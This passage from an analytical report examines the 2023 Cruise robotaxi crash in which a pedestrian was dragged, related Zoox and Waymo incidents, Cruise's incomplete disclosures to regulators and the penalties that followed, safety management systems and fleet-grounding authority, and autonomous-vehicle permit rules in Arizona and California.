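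The public documents also do not explain how the update worked. Cruise might have improved the software's judgement of where an impact had occurred, or it might have made the car stay still after any collision with a possible person. Either change would have prevented the dragging on 2 October, but only the second would protect someone whom the software again placed on the wrong side of the car, or someone who really was hit by the side of the car and then fell underneath. Rerunning the October data, as Uber did with data from the Tempe crash, could not show which change Cruise had made.

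NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians in January 2025. It noted that the Cruise vehicle had taken avoiding action in all five pedestrian collisions, three of which caused injuries, but could not prevent contact. It is reassuring that the cars responded to pedestrians, though the October taxi also counts as having done so, a quarter of a second before impact. By then Cruise had ceased operations, and NHTSA reported no test of the updated software.

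### Later cases at Zoox and Waymo

The hazard appeared in a milder form on 8 May 2025, when an electric scooter ran into an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi at an intersection in San Francisco and the rider fell beside it. The taxi began to move and then stopped without touching the rider again, according to Carrier Management (2025). Zoox suspended its road operations for a review and recalled 270 vehicles. heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes the company's statement that the taxi was stationary when the scooter hit it and that the rider had only minor injuries.

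Zoox explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car at or near a standstill could start moving while no longer detecting a person lying right next to it. Like Cruise's software, Zoox's could lose track of someone on the ground at close range and then act as if the space were empty. The update improved tracking and added further protection against moving when a person is near.

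Zoox argued that the risk does not arise at higher speeds because its cars are highly unlikely to lose track of a person while moving, and because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Cruise's taxi lost track of a pedestrian while moving, although another car had hit her first and Zoox's sensors may perform better. The separate system is a useful safeguard because it does not depend on the kind of tracking that failed in Cruise's car. But Cruise's car also alerted remote staff, and the alert had no effect because the car did not wait for them to respond. In its explanation, Zoox says that its system notifies staff but does not say that it holds the car still until they answer.

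A person or animal can also get under a car without being hit. In late 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran over a cat called KitKat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), video shows the cat under the stationary taxi for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to coax it out, before the taxi pulled away. A rule that applies only after an impact would not have protected the cat. Most drivers would have taken the woman's behaviour as a warning, even if they could not see the cat.

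Waymo's response to a collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 was much closer to the requirement derived above. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the 9-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and ran into the road in front of it. The Waymo taxi, with nobody on board, braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the taxi to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

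In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi moved before anyone could advise it, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. In Santa Monica, a person called the emergency services and decided when the car should move, so the taxi blocked the lane until somebody had looked at the situation, then cleared it.

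The Santa Monica case was also far easier because the girl stood up and walked away in daylight, so both the software and the agent could easily locate her. The collision does not show what a Waymo taxi would do after running over someone and losing track of them. The NTSB has not yet reported how long the taxi waited, whether its software required it to wait, or what the agent checked before moving it.

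Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, more than twice its taxi's speed at contact. The comparison covers only the moments before contact. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it asked whether the taxi should have been going more slowly so close to a school at drop-off time. It said it would also examine Waymo's "post-impact response", which the agency's voluntary guidance had covered since 2017.

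## What Cruise told regulators, and the reviews and penalties that followed

On the morning after the San Francisco crash, Cruise briefed several public officials without mentioning that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by then. Most of the evidence about these briefings comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired the day after California suspended its permits. The report is the main part of Cruise's filing (Cruise, 2024), which also contains Exponent's analysis.

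### How the news travelled inside Cruise

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | Remote assistance staff connect to the taxi while it is dragging the pedestrian |
| 9:32 p.m. | The taxi sends Cruise a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 10:17 p.m. | Contractors reach the scene, and one photographs a trail of blood along the taxi's path |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement about the Nissan's role |
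| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video showing the dragging becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel of 77 employees that the taxi drove on after stopping |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting at which staff discuss the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | The channel receives a link to the 45-second video |
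| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the press statement as it is |
| 10:05 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | Cruise briefs the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV, the CPUC and three city agencies, in that order |

The remote staff, who worked for a contractor, saw the dragging first, but Cruise apparently didn't interview them until 10 October. Wood had to work out what had happened from the remote assistance data, and Quinn Emanuel identified no Cruise employee who had looked at it before him. Koopman warns that this finding is easy to misread, because the remote staff were not Cruise employees.

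Cruise at first classified the crash as a minor collision and took about two hours to raise it to the highest level. Senior staff who joined the discussion around midnight focused on news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, responded to a message that morning about the taxi's further movement by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place.

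### The video briefings

Cruise usually showed officials a video of an incident and then answered their questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff discussed where to end the video and chose to show the full 45 seconds so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the taxi's further movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an explanation in case NHTSA asked about it. They did not plan to raise it themselves because they expected the video to "speak for itself".

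Wood played the video from his home computer over a poor connection, and at the NHTSA meeting it froze and went blank. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. An official asked whether remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped and whether the sensors could detect it. Wood answered yes to both. The second answer was at best partly true, because the ADS had only briefly detected her legs.

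Accounts differ on whether Wood or an official then remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move with a pedestrian underneath. They were probably talking about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the taxi had already done this. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., and an official later told the company that the agency had learned of the dragging from it.

The DMV meeting is the most disputed. Beforehand, David Estrada, Cruise's head of government affairs, emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped. Several Cruise participants remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic search of Wood's computer did not settle which version was played.

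Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood probably did play the full video, but that the connection may well have hidden the dragging. Some officials may also have looked away in shock. Wood and a colleague recalled him saying that the taxi had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Officials who knew the term would have understood that the taxi had tried to reach a safe stop, but not that a woman was underneath it.

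Minutes after the meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that no regulator had "really clued in" to the taxi's movement. Cruise did not contact the DMV to correct this. On 10 October, the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise showed it a nine-minute video from six of them, without the lower front views that showed the impact and pull-over most clearly. Officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

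The CPUC received only a phone call on 3 October, from a Cruise manager who followed talking points that omitted the dragging. The manager says he offered to show the video and the CPUC's analyst declined, but the analyst swore that the manager made no such offer. Cruise's internal messages support the manager's account, though the earliest dates from a week after the call. When the CPUC requested information in writing, Cruise took the full two weeks allowed. It attached the full video to its answer of 19 October, but the answer described the taxi "pulling out of the lane" without mentioning the pedestrian underneath.

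In the briefing for San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, Cruise again did not volunteer that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, but this time the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the taxi had stopped and then moved again, and the group watched the video up to half a dozen times. Other briefings might have gone the same way with a better connection. Two of the four Cruise employees present had not seen the video before, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". Some of Cruise's government affairs staff had been reluctant to show it to the transport agency, which they regarded as an adversary.

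Cruise's plan could therefore work only if the video played through and everybody watched it to the end. Wood could have made both conditions unnecessary by telling officials about the dragging in a single sentence. The connection problems explain why officials missed the dragging, but not why Cruise's staff, who could tell that the video was failing, didn't say what it was supposed to show.

### The written reports to NHTSA

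A standing NHTSA order required Cruise to report the crash within one day and to update the report after 10 and 30 days. Each report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first report and has said he did not know about the dragging. The communications director and Fenrick, who had called the movement the biggest issue that morning, both approved the draft.

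Cruise's staff changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the taxi to "deflecting" her in the draft report, and added that she had passed "completely" through the taxi's lane. Nobody discussed adding that the taxi had dragged her. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after it had sent NHTSA the video that showed the dragging.

For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were "any updates to this incident", particularly about the pedestrian's condition. An employee who dealt with the police replied, "Unfortunately no." He was answering only about the pedestrian's condition, but the paralegal thought he was answering both questions and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise's rules required a second person to approve a report only if the paralegal decided something had changed.

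The third report, in early November, was the first to state that the taxi had pulled the pedestrian forward. Cruise added this at GM's urging. One of Cruise's lawyers had argued that it was unnecessary because the upcoming recall report would cover it. Some staff believed that the reports only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. Quinn Emanuel found this belief hard to reconcile with an order that asks for "post-crash details".

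The law firm criticises Cruise for giving a paralegal so much responsibility with little oversight. Koopman points out that this explanation is hard to reconcile with senior staff having approved the first report. The written reports are also harder to excuse than the briefings, because a bad internet connection cannot explain an omission from a written report.

### What the press heard

Cruise's communications team told reporters, as background, that the taxi had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not know this was wrong when it drafted the line shortly after midnight. Its senior members knew by the end of the 6:45 a.m. meeting, but the team kept using the line into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. The team also kept showing reporters a video that ended at the impact. According to one participant, leaders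 thought Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on.

On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its taxi had dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, as a San Francisco politician had told him. Cruise did not respond, and Forbes published the claim the next day. The "complete stop" line stayed in Cruise's communications plan until 13 October, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this." The head of communications had argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

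Cruise might have been justified in staying silent, but not in repeating a statement after learning it was false. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, considers this the "undeniably egregious" part of the affair and concludes that Cruise eventually misled the public intentionally. He credits Quinn Emanuel with examining the matter, which did not appear to be part of its assignment, but thinks the firm softened its conclusions.

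### Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent

The law firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and played it to three city agencies the same day. A company that wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have shown it to officials who were likely to pass it on. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

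This is good evidence against a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging, but much weaker evidence about what individuals did once they saw that officials had missed it. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that colleagues were relieved after the DMV meeting, one of whom reportedly said "we dodged a bullet", though some of these accounts are second-hand. The law firm replies that relief afterwards does not prove an intention to deceive beforehand. That is true, but someone who notices a false impression and chooses not to correct it is also misleading people, even if a poor connection first created it.

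Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise's management for poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise sent different people to each briefing, and some of them learned of the dragging only when the officials did. No senior person took charge of what Cruise disclosed, and the company disbanded its crisis team within a day of the crash. Three weeks later, the chief executive, chief operating officer and chief legal officer were still trying to work out what staff had told the DMV. When Cruise released the report, it accepted the conclusions and promised to act on every recommendation.

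The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators, so it decided which video Wood had probably played by weighing the detailed recollections of Cruise's staff against the DMV's brief written account. It also failed to reach several contractors who had been at the scene or had watched remotely, some of whom Cruise had already laid off. It did not consider these missing interviews essential, and it described its review as unfinished.

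Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's report contains little about GM, which owned about 79% of Cruise's parent company. The report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length, but it doesn't name or quote anyone at GM, even when describing how GM pressed Cruise to correct the third NHTSA report. Smith also criticises the blacked-out passages in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of exterior camera views. He objects to Cruise's talk of "rebuilding" trust because it implies that the company once had it, and would rather ask what Cruise must do to earn it.

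Koopman mainly objects that Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's wider safety practices from their reviews, so neither assessed whether the company's engineering and emergency procedures were adequate. He also finds no explanation for the initial "minor collision" label, or for the gap between what the remote staff saw and what headquarters knew. He regards both as safety failures that better relations with regulators would not have fixed.

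### Suspension, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect, on two grounds. It said the taxi's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's driverless cars could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure on 3 October to disclose the pull-over had hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars. To recover the permits, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and account for the incomplete information. Within days, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

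The CPUC began its own proceedings on 1 December. It accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and then publicly claiming to have "proactively shared" it. In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to supply more data on collisions and stopped cars. The financial penalties that followed were small for a subsidiary of GM.

| Date | Authority | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
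| June 2024 | CPUC | Settlement over incomplete information and misleading public comments | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order over incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| 14 November 2024 | Justice Department | Deferred prosecution agreement over a false report | $500,000 |

The CPUC settlement equals $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Under the consent order, Cruise also had to submit a plan for correcting its reporting and give NHTSA more information about its operations.

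The Justice Department agreement bears most directly on Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge eventually if the company kept to the terms. A company may accept such an agreement to avoid a trial, so the admission does not establish what any particular employee was thinking, but it does mean that the law firm's preliminary finding should not be cited as conclusive.

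Vogt resigned in November 2023. Cruise reported that nine more people left in December, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams, and that its chief product officer and head of communications had also left. On 14 December the company announced that it was cutting 24% of its workforce.

Cruise had not resumed its driverless taxi service when GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the business. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It kept some engineers to work on driver assistance for its own cars. In February 2025, Cruise laid off about half of its remaining staff.

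Koopman says that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. The suspension order supports this only in part, because the DMV's first ground would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything on 3 October. Prompt disclosure might still have shortened the suspension and would have removed the basis for the three financial penalties. GM's stated reasons were commercial, but a year without driverless service can only have weakened the commercial case.

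### Incident reports as safety evidence

A safety case that relies on monitoring after launch, as UL 4600 requires, depends on the developer and its regulators finding out when a car does something dangerous. Incomplete incident reports undermine that part of the argument.

A developer might offer its crash reports as evidence that its cars stay still after hitting a person. Cruise's first two reports would have appeared consistent with that claim even though the crash refuted it, because they described the car braking and hitting a pedestrian but omitted that it then moved again.

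Unreported events also weaken statistics based on the reports. If a fleet reports no events of some kind over 5 million miles, and its reports would have included every such event, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one per 1.7 million miles. If the reports would have included only half of such events, the limit rises to about one per 830,000 miles. A reader who does not know what share of events the reports leave out cannot calculate a limit. The omissions are also unlikely to be random, since companies have most reason to leave out the events that embarrass them.

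Honest staff can produce the same gap. Before filing the second report, the paralegal checked Cruise's incident database and saw no updates. Photographs of the scene, including the trail of blood, had been in that database since 2:23 a.m. on 3 October, but nobody had added an entry stating that the taxi had moved. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve each report. This would help if the engineer checked the recordings as well as the draft.

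A regulator or independent assessor can test a developer's reports by choosing crashes at random and comparing the written accounts with the video, the remote assistance logs and the police records. The video has to run until the vehicle makes its final stop, because the 14-second clip that Cruise's taxi sent three minutes after the crash would have matched the company's first written report.

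## Safety management systems and the authority to stop a fleet

An accurate crash report protects people only if someone who reads it can act on it, including by taking vehicles off the road. A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring risk, with named people accountable. Uber ATG had no SMS at the time of the Tempe crash in March 2018 and started to build one afterwards. Cruise already had one by October 2023, according to General Motors. That month, two executives decided to keep its driverless taxis running the day after the San Francisco crash.

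### The four parts, applied to phone use

The US Federal Aviation Administration divides an SMS into four parts, and the NTSB used the same division to assess Uber ATG. Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. In safety risk management, a company decides whether a hazard needs a new or revised control. In safety assurance, it keeps checking whether the controls work and looks for new risks. Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber knew that some of its test operators used their phones at the wheel, and each part would have addressed this differently.

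Uber's policy banned phones and set a penalty for violations, but the ban was part of a longer booklet and operators did not sign for it separately. The policy also placed duties only on the operators. A fuller policy would specify which manager is responsible for operators' attention, how often that manager has to check it, and how much phone use is enough to halt testing.

Uber should have started risk management in autumn 2017, when it planned to cut the crew from two to one. Someone other than the managers who wanted more cars on the road would then have asked what problems, such as phone use, the second person had been preventing. Uber could have delayed the change until it had cameras that detect inattention, or shortened the shifts, in which operators could drive for up to 10 hours. After the crash, Uber limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break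 after two.

Suppose managers watch 100 randomly chosen trips a week and halt single-operator testing if they find phone use on three or more. If operators use their phones on 10% of all trips, the managers will almost certainly halt testing in the first week. If the rate is 1%, which the company might tolerate for a short time, they will still halt testing about one week in 13. Uber could reduce these unnecessary halts by having managers review a larger sample before halting tests.

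Safety promotion would include explaining to operators why attention fades, telling them what the video checks had found, and making it safe for them to admit a lapse.

Information also has to pass between the four parts. Uber's managers caught 18 operators using phones in 11 months and treated each case as a disciplinary matter. In a working SMS, those cases would also have gone to whoever approved the single-operator car, because they undermined the assumption behind the approval. Any cases from before the switch to one operator would have been a reason not to switch.

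### Uber ATG's reorganisation

After the crash, Uber ATG carried out an internal assessment and commissioned an external review. The external reviewers recommended that it develop a safety management system with help from people experienced with such systems, appoint senior managers for operational safety and operator training, and make unannounced checks on operators.

Uber created a separate safety department, hired a head with a long background in safety management, and put someone from aviation safety in charge of operational safety. It also moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department, making them independent of development and testing. Before the crash, the head of operations had in effect been judging the safety of his own tests. However, safety staff who no longer work alongside the engineers hear less about problems informally, so they need guaranteed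 access to test data and notice of design changes.

Uber also introduced "concern reporting", which allowed any employee to report a problem and request that testing stop. Robbie Miller, who had warned executives by email shortly before the Tempe crash, could have used it to make a formal request. But as the NTSB describes it, employees could request a suspension but not impose one. The NTSB does not say who decided on these requests, how soon they had to answer, or whether anyone made one. A request that managers can leave unanswered achieves little more than Miller's email did. A stronger version would pause the affected tests until a named person outside operations gave written reasons for resuming. Such pauses would have disrupted Uber's work very little while it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

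In May 2019, Uber ATG told investigators that it expected to take four to five years to fully implement its safety management system (SMS), finishing by 2024. The NTSB recommended that it complete the implementation. Aurora bought the unit in January 2021, about 20 months after Uber ATG gave that estimate, so nobody can assess the SMS that Uber had planned. TÜV SÜD later audited Aurora's SMS, but the audit does not establish how much of Uber's plan survived the sale.

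Four to five years seems too long to wait for every safeguard when a company is already testing on public roads, and Uber brought back the second operator and installed attention-monitoring cameras before the full system was in place. Other parts of an SMS take longer, such as collecting enough data to spot trends and persuading staff that they can report their own mistakes without punishment. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but concluded only that the SMS plan and better oversight of operators began to address Uber's deficiencies.

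### Cruise's decision not to ground its fleet

General Motors wrote in its annual report for 2022 that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible". It added in the same sentence that safety, supported by Cruise's SMS, would remain "the gating metric", meaning that Cruise would expand only as fast as its safety results allowed.

The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise filed with the CPUC, describes how the company's leaders applied this principle after the crash. At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October 2023, members of the safety and engineering teams told senior leaders that the taxi had moved forward and dragged the pedestrian. They raised the question of grounding the fleet until engineers had developed a "hot fix", a rapid software change to help the cars detect pedestrians, including anyone underneath.

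Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against grounding the fleet. They considered the data insufficient to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving and safety records. Vogt reportedly described the crash as extremely rare and as an "edge case". Quinn Emanuel does not say who raised the question, whether the teams recommended grounding or only asked about it, or whether anyone objected to the decision.

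Cruise's overall safety record was relevant to the decision to ground its fleet, but it was weak evidence about a specific fault that engineers had just found. Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. If its taxis hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers did, grounding them would have moved passengers into more dangerous cars, though a pause of a few days would have moved few passengers.

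The shortage of data was also a reason for caution. If a fleet has one crash of a given kind in 5 million miles, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. If the fleet then drove 20,000 miles a day for three weeks, it would add 420,000 miles.

| True rate of such crashes | Chance of another within three weeks |
|---|---|
| One per 200 million miles | 0.2% |
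| One per 5 million miles | 8% |
| One per 900,000 miles | 37% |

Cruise took about three weeks to produce its own estimate of the rate. On 3 October, Vogt and West could not have ruled out the bottom row from the crash record alone. By requiring enough data to justify stopping, they placed the burden of proof on anyone who doubted the cars were safe, whereas a safety case places it on those who want to operate them.

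The whole sequence, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the taxi's path, could fairly be called an "edge case". But the fault was more general, because a taxi could also misjudge the point of contact and drive on after other kinds of collision.

Cruise also had options short of grounding every car, such as putting safety operators back on board or making each car wait after a collision until remote staff released it. Quinn Emanuel does not report any discussion of these options, but the firm was investigating disclosure, so its account of the meeting may leave out engineering details.

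Cruise's crisis team held its last meeting about the crash that evening. Some employees proposed that a smaller group from communications, engineering and regulatory affairs keep following the case. The chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set up the group, so it could not revisit the decision as Cruise learned more. Cruise had a playbook for its most serious incidents, covering mobilisation, the scene, next steps and recovery. One interviewee told Quinn Emanuel that staff "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". The firm's summary of the playbook includes no criterion for grounding the fleet, though the full document may have contained one.

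After the DMV's suspension order, Cruise paused all driverless operations but kept testing with people on board. It told NHTSA that it wanted to rebuild public trust and that the pause was "not related to any new on-road incidents". Cruise could have made the same change on 3 October, when its own staff raised the question of pausing driverless operations.

### What real authority requires

Quinn Emanuel's account of the 12:40 meeting portrays the safety staff as advisers. They presented an analysis and raised a question, and the chief executive and chief operating officer answered it. The account does not mention a safety executive with a say in the decision.

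Cruise created a chief safety officer position after the crash. Quinn Emanuel had recommended that such an officer help approve crash reports, and that a regulatory team, including safety staff, report to the chief executive with board oversight. It made no recommendation about who should be able to ground the fleet. A safety officer who can only approve reports may be able to correct them but not to prevent another crash. Koopman argues that Cruise needed fundamental changes to its technology, operating procedures and crisis response as well as its regulatory compliance.

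A chief safety officer should be able to stop driverless operations immediately and alone, but a restart should need the agreement of both the officer and others. The rules should differ because wrongly continuing can kill someone, while a needless stop loses fares and inconveniences passengers. An overcautious officer could still keep a safe fleet off the road for months. The board can limit that risk by reviewing each stop within a few days and requiring the officer to state what evidence would end it. The order also has to specify how the cars stop. Hundreds of taxis halting wherever they were would block streets and fire engines, so they should normally finish their trips and return to a depot.

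The officer also needs direct access to the board, because the chief executive may be the one who refused to stop the fleet. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third crash report to NHTSA at GM's urging, which illustrates the value of pressure from outside a company's management. Cruise's chief legal officer had not reviewed the first two reports, and he asked for a copy of the first only on the day he spoke to GM.

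A safety officer also needs direct access to information. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging hours before its crisis team did, so an officer who relied on the crisis team would have learned just as late. The officer should automatically receive an alert and the video after any collision that may involve a person, and should be able to question remote staff directly, including contractors. Analysts who report to the officer should be able to examine the data without waiting for the engineering department's conclusions.

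Finally, the officer needs protection from commercial pressure. On 3 October, Cruise's leaders were trying to convince reporters that the Nissan had caused the crash, and grounding the taxis that afternoon could have looked like an admission of fault. No direct evidence shows that this influenced Vogt and West, but an officer with no responsibility for publicity or expansion would have been in a better position to decide whether to ground them. The company should not tie the officer's pay to launch dates or mileage, and only the board should be able to dismiss the officer.

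### What an audit can check

An SMS does not automatically provide these powers. The NTSB asked Uber ATG for a system that included, at a minimum, the four parts used in aviation. A company could have all four and still let its chief executive overrule the safety department. Aurora's Safety Review Board involves more people in such decisions, but the decisions remain within management.

An auditor can learn more from how a company has used its power to stop its fleet than from its written procedures. The auditor could ask for every request to suspend operations over the past two years, how long each took to resolve, and why any were refused. If there were no requests, either the company had unusually few safety problems or its staff did not think asking was worthwhile. The auditor could check the company's own crash records to tell which.

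An unannounced drill would test the same powers under pressure. One evening, the auditor could give the safety officer on duty a simulated report that a car has dragged someone, then measure how long the officer takes to obtain the video, decide what to do and recall the fleet. Cruise would probably have done badly, since its staff received the full video about nine hours after the crash.

### Whether an SMS reduces accidents

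The NTSB based its recommendation on the gaps it found at Uber ATG, not on a comparison of accident rates with and without an SMS. Its reasoning is persuasive on phone use, because regular checks would have exposed a practice that led directly to the crash. It is less clear how much an SMS would help with faults nobody has thought to look for, such as software that loses track of a pedestrian after an impact.

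Cruise's experience suggests that having an SMS is not enough, though an SMS may still be useful, since nobody knows how many crashes Cruise's system prevented. Both outside investigations excluded the company's wider safety practices, so the public cannot tell whether the system was badly designed or Cruise's leaders did not follow it.

Crash counts are a slow way to measure the effect of an SMS. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per 5 million miles, and an SMS halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need about 225 million miles of driving before the change and as many after it. It would also update its software many times over that distance, so it could not be sure which change had reduced the crashes. Uber's record after its reforms is even less informative, because the company had moved its tests to a slow, one-mile loop.

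Counts of reported problems can also mislead. Employees report more when they begin to trust a reporting system, so a company that is becoming safer may appear to be getting worse.

A company can get a quicker answer by measuring a hazard that the SMS is supposed to control. If operators used phones on 10% of trips before a reform and 1% afterwards, about 100 randomly chosen trips from each period would usually be enough to detect the change. Uber had cameras facing its operators before and after the crash, so it could have made this comparison within weeks. The comparison would have shown whether Uber had gained control of the hazard that contributed to Herzberg's death, although a fall in phone use would not prove that fewer people would die.

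## Permits granted on developers' own evidence

Uber's cameras could have shown how often its operators used their phones, but no official in Arizona was required to ask for the footage. Arizona let companies test automated vehicles without applying for permission, as long as someone was on board. California required permits, but its officials had to rely largely on what applicants told them.

### Arizona's executive orders

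When Uber began testing in Arizona, an August 2015 executive order governed automated vehicles there. According to the NTSB, the order's only requirement for operating an ADS was that someone, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, direct its movement if necessary. The order did not require the state transport department to ask for applications.

The governor issued another order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash. Companies testing with nobody on board now had to send the department a written statement acknowledging that their vehicles:

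- complied with federal safety standards or had an exemption
- could reach a minimal risk condition
- met the requirements for registration, licensing and insurance.

The department had no process for verifying these statements. Companies whose vehicles had a person on board only had to follow existing laws and policies, so Uber filed nothing.

Uber could probably have signed most of such a statement honestly. Its Volvos met the federal standards, which did not cover driving systems, and almost any stop may qualify as a minimal risk condition. Checking the statement would have done little good because it did not address whether operators watched the road or how the software handled people crossing between junctions.

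The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. Such a group could have asked Uber for its video checks and learned that the company recorded only the infractions it found. The NTSB also asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

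Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But in November 2019 another company could still test there exactly as Uber had, and the NTSB criticised the state for its inaction.

Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance. The state asked companies testing above 25 mph either to put a second operator in the front of the car or to give a single operator extra training. A police officer can check for a second operator by looking through the window. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had obtained one. The NTSB cautioned that no comprehensive study had measured how well such state rules work.

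### California's two permits

In California, the DMV decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry passengers commercially. The table lists the main requirements before the 2026 rules, based on information from the NTSB and the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023).

| Permit | What the developer had to do or provide |
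|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a safety operator | Train operators and test in controlled conditions first; report crashes, and report disengagements every year |
| DMV: testing with nobody on board | Test extensively in controlled conditions that closely simulate the ODD; monitor the vehicle remotely at all times |
| DMV: deployment | Obtain approval for the ODD; supply a plan for interactions with police and fire crews |
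| CPUC: driverless service with fares | Hold the DMV deployment permit; submit the approved ODD and a passenger safety plan |

DMV staff could ask an applicant for clarification or more documents. By January 2019 the department had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, one for testing without one, and none for deployment. The later stages were evidently much harder to reach, but these numbers do not show whether that was because of the DMV's review or the state of the technology.

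A company's passenger safety plan had to explain how riders would find the right vehicle, contact staff and make complaints, and how the company would protect them from hostile people and serve riders with disabilities. The required topics mostly concerned people inside the car, and none specifically concerned a pedestrian the car had hit. CPUC staff checked that the plan was complete and its methods reasonable.

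### The vote of August 2023

In December 2022, Cruise asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It could already charge in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and offer free driverless rides everywhere at any time.

San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They had records of 92 unplanned stops by automated vehicles, mostly Cruise's, reported through 911 calls between 29 May and 31 December 2022. They wanted the CPUC to set measures of readiness and publish the data for at least 30 days before any expansion. They also asked it to keep the service out of downtown and rush hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps. Cruise replied that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the DMV.

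The CPUC largely agreed with Cruise. It wrote that the DMV had authority over a vehicle's technical ability to drive safely, and that the CPUC's own rules set no performance thresholds. It declined to change the DMV-approved ODD or limit the fleet. San Francisco objected to a draft of the decision. In comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, the city said the CPUC was pointing to DMV approvals as if it had no power to address the hazards itself.

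The CPUC also treated the evidence unevenly. San Francisco had calculated from about 790,000 miles of driving that Cruise's cars had injury crashes much more often than human drivers. The CPUC found the sample too small and the comparison with a national average misleading. It added that in three of the four crashes it thought the city had used, someone else had rear-ended the Cruise car. These are good objections. With four crashes in 790,000 miles, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one crash per 725,000 miles to one per 77,000.

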